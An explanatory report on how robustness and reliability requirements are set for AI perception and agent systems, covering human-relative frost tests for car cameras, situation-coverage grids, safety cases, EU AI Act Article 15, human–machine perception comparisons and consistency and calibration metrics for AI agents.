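The software has to meet these requirements on average over many pictures, not on each one. The limits vary widely between types of image change. On the same scale, people tolerated blur up to 0.98 but random colour changes only up to 0.48. The limits also depend on the photographs used. The frost limit dropped to 0.61 with the small, blurry pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. It would not have to repeat the experiment for every new picture from the same source, because random subsets of the answers gave much the same curves as the whole set.

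The time limit probably makes the range too narrow, because a driver can look at a frosted windscreen for longer than a fifth of a second and would recognise cars that the participants missed. Too little data could have the opposite effect, because a small fall in human accuracy would go undetected and the range would extend somewhat beyond the point where people start to do worse.

### What the check found

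Hu and colleagues ran their check on 13 of the best image classifiers of the time. For each change, a program drew batches of photographs, altered them by random amounts within the human-tolerated range and compared the results with those for the originals. Frost lowered ResNet50's accuracy only from 99.57% to 99.07%, but this more than doubled its errors, from 43 to 93 in every 10,000 pictures. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, frost lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about two to five percentage points.

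None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because a classifier fails whenever the results are too uncertain to show that it passes. With random noise, for example, ResNet50 fell short by 0.45 points, and the standard deviation of that estimate was 0.61 points. To pass with that much uncertainty, a classifier would need to score a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clear ones. ResNet50 could not do this because it already got 99.5% of the clear ones right. Larger batches would reduce the uncertainty and make the test fairer. Several classifiers did reach the target for keeping their answers, though not by enough to rule out luck.

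The check was more useful for finding weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. Those benchmarks apply each change at five preset strengths, which often leaves out part of the range that people tolerate. One classifier came second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures, both on the benchmark and in the new check, but last for keeping its answers unchanged. Its good average accuracy did not show that compression had changed many of its individual decisions. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 kinds of image damage in a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, and concluded that the gap between machine and human robustness was larger than earlier tests had suggested.

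### What a single picture leaves out

Hu and colleagues dropped every checklist entry that involved time, because altering a single image cannot represent it. But a car's camera produces a stream of images, and the danger often depends on the sequence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through an example in which an automated car approaches a stopped one. The car's detector passes its findings to a tracker, which keeps track of objects from one image to the next. If the detector misses the stopped car nine times in a row, the tracker drops it, and five more misses lead to a crash. A requirement for average accuracy counts fourteen scattered misses, which may do no harm, the same as fourteen in a row.

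The requirements can also miss failures on rare objects. The participants only had to separate cars from everything else, and the requirements compare each altered picture with its original, so a requirement about frost will not reveal that the software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry on a clear day. Some changes are also hard to produce by formula. The position paper leaves open how to write a requirement for a pedestrian who changes clothes, or for a shadow that covers part of an object people can still recognise.

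Besides seeing the woman at the kerb, a driver has to judge whether she is about to step out, perhaps from the way she turns her head, and "car or not car" does not test this. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) takes a first step by counting an object as relevant if the car would have to respond to it under minimum rules of behaviour. A tester could then ignore a missed pedestrian behind a shop window and concentrate on the one at the crossing. This would determine which people the software must detect, but would not test whether it can predict what they will do next.

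Finally, the method sets no requirement for frost too thick for people to see through. A careful driver who cannot see slows down or stops, so the machine needs a separate requirement to do the same.

### Listing situations instead of pixels

A maker can instead start with its declared operating conditions, such as "city streets, above freezing, day and night", and require the software to work in all of them. This description is too coarse to specify the pictures themselves, so Abrecht and colleagues suggest using it to plan where and when to collect data. Recordings of real streets in many kinds of weather will include details that nobody thought to specify and that a test track or simulator may lack.

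Engineers must still decide how many kinds of bad weather, dirt and damage are enough. One method is *situation coverage*, in which they divide the possible conditions into a grid and count how many cells they have dealt with. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a grid to write requirements for car cameras.

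The method starts from an existing list of thirty things that can degrade a camera's output. These fall into five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, use, environment, and interference from the rest of the car. Experts would remove any that do not alter the picture itself and give each of the rest a few possible states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, low or high. A program then lists every combination of states within each group and deletes those that make no sense. The use group, which includes scratches, dirt and knocks, gives 108 combinations.

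Each row sets the conditions for an ordinary performance requirement. In the paper's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the software must correctly locate every pedestrian on or near the crossing under the conditions in the chosen row. The first row describes a camera with nothing wrong, and the last describes one knocked out of place by an impact, with a dirty, blocked and badly scratched lens. A tester can see which rows the software has passed and which have not been tested.

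The five grids have 252 rows in total, which is manageable. But they combine factors only within a group, so an obstructed lens (use) at dusk (environment) is not in any of them. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would give about 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical rows to future work.

The paper's definitions of the states are also weak. It calls a scratch "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so the AI would meet a requirement to work with "low" scratches by definition and could never meet one to work with "high" scratches. Engineers could avoid this problem by using visual change to define the states according to what people can still see, without reference to the software they are testing.

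The paper is a proposal, and its expert consultation is only illustrative. It is also unclear whether filling in a grid finds faults. In 2019, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* found little evidence on how well tests built this way detect faults, and concluded that nobody could say how much confidence the tests deserved.

### Known and unknown dangers

No grid can list every situation in an open environment, and the international standard ISO 21448 makes this limit part of the engineering process. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the dangers that can arise when nothing in the car is broken. For example, a camera that works exactly as designed may still not be good enough on a frosty morning.

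Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's chain of events, in which a condition on the road exposes a weakness in the software, the software gives a wrong output, and the car may then do something dangerous. Suppose the software has never seen a certain design of stop sign. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires the car to stop, its output is wrong but nobody is in danger. If it ignores the sign, the car may drive into the junction.

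The standard sorts scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. For the frosted camera, the four categories might contain the following:

| | Known to the maker | Unknown to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Thick frost hides pedestrians | Thin frost and a low sun hide a man carrying a mattress |
| **Not dangerous** | The software copes with light rain | The software would cope with hail, but nobody has tried it |

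If the man with the mattress appears during a test drive, that scenario becomes known, and the maker can work on making it safe, perhaps by adding a sensor that still works in low sun. For scenarios that stay unknown, the maker must validate that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also monitor the cars in use, to check its estimate of that risk and to catch new dangers as the world changes.

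This is a more realistic starting point than a complete specification, but the maker then has the awkward task of estimating the risk from things it has never seen. One clue is how often test drives still turn up something new. If they add ten scenarios a week to the list of known dangerous scenarios, the list is far from complete.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence, such as a frost test, a grid of camera faults and a record of test drives, into an argument that a car is safe. None of these shows that by itself. The safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. AMLAS, a six-stage guide that Shahbeigi and colleagues draw on, explains how to build a safety case for parts that use machine learning.

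For the frosted camera, the main claim might be that the car will not hit anyone on a crossing within its operating conditions. The claims underneath it could be:

- The software finds pedestrians at 50 metres in every row of the grid (evidence: test results for each row).
- Frost up to a visual change of 0.84 does not make it less accurate (evidence: the check devised by Hu and colleagues).
- The car notices thicker frost and stops safely (evidence: trials with iced lenses).
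- Scenarios that nobody has listed add little risk (evidence: test drives, and later the record of cars in use).

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a safety case framework that treats some of these links as contracts. The learned component has to reach a stated performance, but only if its inputs meet stated assumptions. Here, the software has to find pedestrians if the frost stays below the limit, so another part of the car has to keep the frost below that limit or react when it goes above. Writing the argument down this way makes a missing piece easier to spot. If nobody has tested whether the car detects thick frost, the main claim is unsupported, however good the other results are.

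One objection to safety cases is that they can be written to persuade. The company that wants permission to sell the car usually writes the safety case, and arguing that the car is safe gives it no reason to look for evidence that the car isn't. The company might leave out a row of the grid in which the software did badly and narrow the declared conditions to match. Every statement in the document could still be true, and a regulator with a few weeks to read a thousand pages might never ask about the missing row.

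A bare test score can be selective too, and a safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so a critic can see which step to attack. This helps only if a critic examines it, so the objection is a good reason to reject a safety case that nobody outside the company has examined, and to give the examiner access to failed tests as well as successful ones. It is also a reason to keep checking the claims against what happens on the road. The members of the public in the British workshops wanted much the same thing when they trusted independent certification.

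### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general requirement for the many kinds of system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for recruiting staff or evaluating their work. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. In the instructions for use, the maker must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured.

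The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings, including from its dealings with people. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system goes on learning after its release, the maker must limit the risk that biased outputs become the material it learns from. (Other parts of the article deal with deliberate attacks.)

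Article 15 contains no numbers and, unlike the British law on self-driving cars, does not name a human standard. Suppose a program sorts 90% of job applications correctly, but only 70% of those from people who describe their careers in an unusual way. The maker has to declare the program's accuracy, but the article does not determine whether 90% is appropriate or whether a fall to 70% is too much. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

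The article does not specify how to measure robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Makers are also waiting for technical standards to fill in the detail. Even a detailed standard could include a method for measuring robustness but no pass mark. Each maker would then still have to argue that its own figure is appropriate.

Late standards have already contributed to a delay in the AI Act's high-risk duties. When the Commission proposed a delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines should be ready before the duties apply, as TRT World reported in *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The law firm CMS also lists late standards and guidance among the reasons, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The duties were due to apply from 2 August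 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

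## How does machine perception compare with human perception in difficult conditions?

A limit based on human sight, like Hu and colleagues' limit for frost, is a sensible target as long as people cope with degraded images better than machines do. For years people clearly did, but in more recent studies the result depends on which machines, which people and which kind of degradation the researchers compare.

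### What makes a comparison fair

The people and the machine have to see the same pictures and choose from the same answers. Many image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and choose among 1,000 categories, including dozens of breeds of dog. Few volunteers know the breeds, so researchers reduce the choice to 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and bottle, and convert the machine's answer to match. Random guessing is then right about 6% of the time. The conversion needs care, because the machine could choose an everyday category more often simply because it covers more of the original 1,000.

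How long to show people each picture is harder to decide. A person given more time will reconsider what she sees, and later stages of her visual system send signals back to earlier ones, whereas many classifiers process a picture in a single pass. Shen and colleagues, the Toronto group that followed up the frost experiment, therefore showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of visual noise to cut short the feedback in people's visual systems. Other researchers allow a few seconds, which measures how well people perform when they can do more than glance.

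The pictures must also range from easy to nearly unrecognizable. People and good classifiers both score close to 100% on clear photographs, and both guess on badly degraded ones, so a test with only one level of difficulty could show a tie even if one does better at other levels.

### LAION-C

Geirhos and colleagues used the 16-category design in 2018 and found that people recognised distorted pictures far better than the neural networks of the time. By 2021 the gap was narrowing. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reported that the best models matched or outperformed people.

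Researchers invented six distortions that were unlikely to appear in a model's training data and applied each, at five strengths, to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories. They tested 58 vision models on the resulting set of just over 130,000 pictures. Nineteen students judged 600 pictures each, 11,400 in all, in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click on a category, and they earned a bonus for high scores. The warm-up used other distortions so that nobody could practise on the ones being tested.

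The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The best model is not the same one in every row.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips and colours sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
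| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short coloured strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with scraps of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The strongest single model averaged 67.5% over all six, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on part of the set. A version of ResNet50, the older classifier from the frost check, scored 19.9%. The leading models now match people, but many others fall well short, including some that may still be in products.

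The machine and the best person are nearly tied in the first three rows. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in a row is the best of about six, and a larger group might well have included someone better. In the other three rows, the machine leads by so much that a larger group probably wouldn't have changed the result.

The lead is harder to interpret. Even at the lightest setting, the stickers hid about two-thirds of the object, and at the heaviest they hid more than nine-tenths. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on the remaining background, as someone might guess "boat" from a strip of water. This shortcut works well on photographs, where boats are usually on water, but it would be a poor way to find a pedestrian in a place where pedestrians seldom walk.

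### Why the older test lost its value

Li and colleagues made up such odd distortions because they no longer trusted ImageNet-C, the standard robustness test since Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. When models were trained only on the clean originals, these distortions were new to them, so a good score showed that a model could handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

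Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web, many of them blurred, grainy or badly compressed. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen similar distortions in training. Li and colleagues give three pieces of evidence for this. They searched LAION, one of these web collections, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. Modern models all score near the top on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C. LAION-C also differs more from LAION than ImageNet-C does, scoring about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures.

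One objection to the second of these is that LAION-C might be hard because it ruins the pictures, not because it is unfamiliar. To check, the researchers trained one model on the new distortions. Its score rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so the pictures still held most of the information it needed, and it had scored poorly before because it hadn't been trained on these distortions.

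ImageNet-C is still useful to a carmaker, because a camera system that copes with frost protects pedestrians just as well if it learned to do so by training on frost. But the test can no longer show how a system will handle conditions that nobody thought to train on. LAION-C is meant to test this, but its distortions, such as mosaics, are artificial, so success on them is only indirect evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar natural conditions.

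### Why the Toronto group found a wider gap

Shen and colleagues tested 21 models against 7,718 online participants in 2024. Their pictures covered the full possible range of visual change, whereas ImageNet-C's preset strengths of frost cover only 44% of it, so the wider gap they reported between humans and machines did not mean that machines had got worse.

Their scoring is strict too. They plot accuracy against visual change, one curve for people and one for the model, and add up the human lead wherever people are ahead:

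Human-relative index = 1 − (average human lead ÷ average human accuracy)

The index reaches 1 only if the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of damage, because a lead in one part of the range can't make up for a deficit in another. ResNet50 averaged 43% over the whole range of frost and had an index of 0.52, which implies people averaged about 81%. Retraining on pictures from the new range raised its index to 0.69. No model reached 1 for accuracy, and the models were weakest on blur. A few beat people at particular levels, mostly by small margins. With one kind of random noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85, where little of the picture is left.

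Neither paper discusses the other, so the explanation for their different conclusions has to come from the study designs. Two of the design differences should have favoured people in the LAION-C study, but the machines still did better. The students in that study had more than ten times as long to look as the participants in the other, and the main comparison used the best of the students instead of the average.

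The type of damage probably matters more. People have dealt with blur, frost and dim light all their lives, but nobody has practised looking through a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and Li and colleagues deliberately included pictures that are hard for people. The choice of models also matters, since eight of the Toronto models were variants of ResNet50. But the Toronto group also tested DINOv2, a large model that led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time, and it too did worse than people. For a frosted camera, the Toronto result is more relevant because it deals with real weather and because a good result in thick frost would not hide a bad one in thin frost.

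### Being wrong about the same pictures

*Error consistency* measures how far two observers fail on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce. It is written κ (kappa):

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the two observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the observers' accuracies are a and b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

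Suppose a driver and a camera system look at the same 100 frosted pictures, and each misses the pedestrian in 20. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on about 68 pictures (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

| Both miss her | Both find her | p_o | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pictures | 80 pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

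In the last row, the two never fail on the same picture.

In the LAION-C study, error consistency between models and people never rose much above 0.4. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have become better than people without becoming more like them. However, only one person judged each picture, so the data can't show how consistent two people's errors would have been. If that figure were also 0.4, the models' errors would be as similar to people's as one person's are to another's.

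### Grading difficulty by what people can do

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers with those of 31 models. The human answers come from a reanalysis of the 2021 laboratory study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which several people judged each set of pictures.

They first had to put the distortions on a common scale, since a setting of 5 for blur and a setting of 5 for contrast have nothing to do with each other. Xu and colleagues rank each by how far it lowers human accuracy:

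Difficulty score = (L_d − L_u) ÷ s_u

A distortion's score is (L_d − L_u) ÷ s_u, where L_d is people's average accuracy on the distorted pictures, L_u is their average accuracy on undistorted ones, and s_u is the standard deviation of the undistorted results. All three use the logit of accuracy, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which spreads out values that bunch up near 100%. For example, using figures close to the study's, people get 89.5% of undistorted pictures right, a logit of 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A blur that lowers their accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, scores (0.85 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −4.6. Any other distortion with the same score is as hard for people as that blur.

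The scores fell into four groups: about as easy as clear pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues dropped the last group because agreement between people and machines is uninformative when neither can see anything. Earlier studies that included such pictures in their averages may have drawn conclusions the data do not support.

They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Agreement here combines error consistency with a second measure, how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. No model came near the human level overall, though several came close on the second measure alone for some moderate distortions. One person's misreading of a picture predicted whether another person would misread it better than it predicted whether any model would.

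A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its mistakes resembled people's. Vision transformers, a newer design, were often more accurate than the older convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their mistakes on moderately distorted pictures were less like people's. On very hard pictures, the transformers' mistakes were more like people's than the convolutional networks' were, and the older networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. Models trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently human-like. Each setting had only four people, so the rankings on any one distortion are rough, but the gap between people and models appears in most of the results.

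### Why unfamiliar errors matter

People on the road allow for what others may fail to see. A pedestrian in a dark coat waits at night because she knows drivers may miss her. A safety driver pays more attention in fog. These habits work because people have the same kind of eyes. If a car's camera has trouble with something that looks clear to the pedestrian, she will not know to wait.

In the Toronto experiments, people did equally well with two kinds of random speckle that differ only mathematically, but most models did better with one than with the other when the speckle was heavy. A test engineer who can't see the difference has no particular reason to test both.

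*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares a small and a larger model that answer questions about pictures. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 70% and 73%, and moderate blur lowered each score by three percentage points. But when asked whether objects plainly visible in everyday photographs were absent, the small model wrongly agreed every time, and the larger one 14% of the time. Few people would have guessed that a system able to name an object in a picture would also agree that it was absent. The test covers only one pair of models, which differ in several ways, and its accuracy measure is crude.

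On the other hand, unfamiliar errors can help when a driver is checking the camera's work. In the worked example, the driver and camera together miss no pedestrians if κ is −0.25 and miss 20 in 100 if κ is 1. So a machine with unfamiliar errors works well with a driver who is independently watching the road, but badly with one who has to decide when to start watching. Xu and colleagues add that people find human-like failures more acceptable, which may be true, but this does not reduce the harm to a pedestrian who is hit.

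### Speech in noise

Hearing shows a similar reversal. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) describes a listening test in which 20 people and several speech recognisers transcribed English recordings with added noise. The noise ranged from somewhat louder than the voice to a tenth of its power. The score is word accuracy, which is 1 minus the ratio of wrong, missing and added words to words spoken.

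| | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet, a recent recogniser | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper (large version), a recent recogniser | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| QuartzNet, an older and smaller recogniser | 94.6% | 58.2% |

QuartzNet almost matched people in quiet conditions but fell far behind in noise, so a test on clean speech would have been badly misleading. Parakeet and Whisper clearly beat people here. Both were trained on huge amounts of speech, much of it noisy, and they also use knowledge of language to infer unclear words. Being able to replay the recordings helped the listeners, but the paper describes them only as coming from diverse backgrounds, so some may not have been native speakers.

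The averages understate Whisper's strangest failures. It sometimes gets stuck repeating words, and on one recording its word accuracy was −2,061%, or about 22 errors for every word spoken. De Oliveira and colleagues count any negative score as zero because a few of these would otherwise dominate the average. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but a hospital would want to know that Whisper can produce a transcript like this, which even a tired typist would not.

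People can also understand some voices better than machines do. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) is about one Czech speaker with impaired control of speech and a breathing tube in the neck. Strangers who heard short recordings made more errors than there were letters in the correct text. Four of the speaker's assistants did better, and the best of them had an error rate of 42%, lower than that of a recogniser built for this one voice. That assistant had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face.

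### Limits of the test or limits of ability?

Firestone objected in 2020 that comparisons like these confuse performance with competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the objection that researchers give people and machines the task in different ways, so a score may not reflect the underlying ability. Hu and colleagues' volunteers, for example, had only a fifth of a second to look.

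*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* mentions differences other than timing: people tire and algorithms don't, and a driver looking for pedestrians can't set aside what she knows about how they behave. Machines can be handicapped too, for instance by a clumsy conversion from 1,000 categories to 16. A case study in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret a machine's results.

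The objection is more serious where people lost. In the Toronto study, people had only a glance and still did better than the machines, so a fairer test would probably have widened their lead. In LAION-C, people lost, but the students had no practice with the distortions, and the model that trained on them improved enormously. People might improve with practice too, so the result supports a claim about first encounters with a strange distortion, not about the limits of human sight.

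In the speech test, people got about 5% of words wrong even when the recording was clean, and at least some of those errors must be slips of typing or memory. Comparing how much noise raised each listener's error rate removes much of the effect of these slips. Noise raised the error rate by 9.5 percentage points for people and 2 for Parakeet, so typing mistakes alone don't explain the machine's advantage.

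In a requirement, performance matters more than competence, because a pedestrian is in the same danger whether the camera system was unable to detect her or was able to but failed. But performance has to be measured under the conditions of use, including how long people have to look. Suppose people find 80% of pedestrians in frosted pictures at a glance and 95% when they can look for two seconds, as a driver often can. A camera system that finds 85% would beat the human baseline measured at a glance, but on the road it would miss three times as many pedestrians as the driver it replaced.

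## How is reliability measured in machines that do cognitive work?

Suppose an airline tests two AI agents on refund requests, and each gets 90% of them right. Agent A always handles nine out of ten kinds of request correctly and always fails on the tenth, perhaps because it misreads the rule on bereavement fares. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every request, regardless of its kind.

If the airline runs every request five times, A succeeds all five times on 90% of them and B on only 59%, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59. B may therefore give different decisions to two customers with identical claims, which A never does. A's fault, like that of the camera system that missed pedestrians only in frost, is also easier to work around, because the airline can send bereavement claims to a person.

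*Outcome consistency* is how regularly a system either succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it from p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. A scores 1, and B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score of an erratic agent. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.71 on average, because some of its tasks would look steadier than they are by chance.

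### Repeated-success scores

Developers score repeated attempts in two ways. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all k succeed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

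Pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer tests five versions of a program and keeps one that works. It is misleading for refunds because the customer gets only one decision, yet a company selling B could truthfully advertise a score of almost 100%.

Companies have begun to publish the stricter score too. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. This score doesn't show how often the model answered the other 37.5% correctly. If it always failed on them, its average accuracy is 62.5% and it behaves like A. If it got them right four times out of five, its average is 92.5% and it is closer to B.

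### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical fields judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures for AI agents. The table gives the main formulas, and the best score on each is 1.

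| Dimension | What the researchers did | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Caused faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
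| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

Consistency covers an agent's steps and running costs as well as its outcomes. Whether the agent takes similar steps each time matters to anyone who has to audit its work. Stable running costs matter because an agent that uses 1,000 units of text on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task is hard to budget for.

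The robustness formula divides by the original accuracy so that an agent's low accuracy does not also lower its robustness score. If rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 80% to 72% and another's from 40% to 36%, both score 0.9. But the ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the agent still scores 1. The prediction-preservation rule for frosted pictures would detect these changes because it compares the answers one by one.

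Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It weights each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, so an agent that commits a medium violation in one task in ten scores 0.95, the same as one that commits a severe violation in one task in twenty.

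### Calibration and discrimination

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. It gave no sign of uncertainty, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as a failure of predictability, which covers two abilities.

*Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred decisions, about eighty should be right. The researchers group the tasks by stated confidence and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen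 failure.

An agent can have either one without the other. The table shows three imaginary agents that each succeed on 70 out of 100 tasks. Each agent's tasks are grouped by its stated level of confidence. The last column uses the predictability formula above, which is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
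| 70% on every task | 1.00 | No better than chance | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 90% on failures | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results a person should check. The second agent reports high confidence in every result, but someone who knows its usual confidence levels could set the limit at 93% and catch every failure. Discrimination therefore matters more to an airline that wants to pass doubtful cases to its staff, while calibration matters more to someone who has to take the number at face value, such as a customer.

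The agents in this study rated their confidence only after finishing a task, so a good score shows that a manager could use the ratings to decide which finished work to check. It does not show that an agent would have recognised a hard task before it started changing bookings.

### Results for 15 models

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

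Besides the five ordinary runs, the researchers tested each agent on five rewordings of every instruction, written by another model. They also made the agent's tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs they renamed data fields and changed date formats.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, though accuracy rose a good deal. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They were better at choosing the same kinds of action on each run than at taking them in the same order.

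Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. People would probably find this surprising, since a clerk hardly notices whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", but is stuck when the booking system goes down. An airline can test how a model handles a system failure before launch, but it can't test every way customers might phrase a request.

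Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can find more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. Models that reason at length before answering were usually more reliable than those that don't, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

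The finding about overall reliability is weaker than these separate results because it depends on how the researchers combined the measures. Outcome consistency, which a customer would notice most, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Stability of steps and costs makes up another two ninths, although reaching the right answer by different steps often does no harm. Resistance to tool faults and format changes makes up two more ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so the total had little room to rise.

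Rabanser and colleagues admit that two benchmarks are a narrow slice of what agents do, and that they tried only one *scaffold* on each, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. They also relied on a language model to judge safety, which may itself make mistakes. Where they could, they set the models to vary their wording as little as possible. Companies often allow more variation to get better answers, so agents in use may be less consistent than those in the study. The small number of tasks matters too: with 26 tasks, each one is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy. (An earlier version of the paper miscalculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.)

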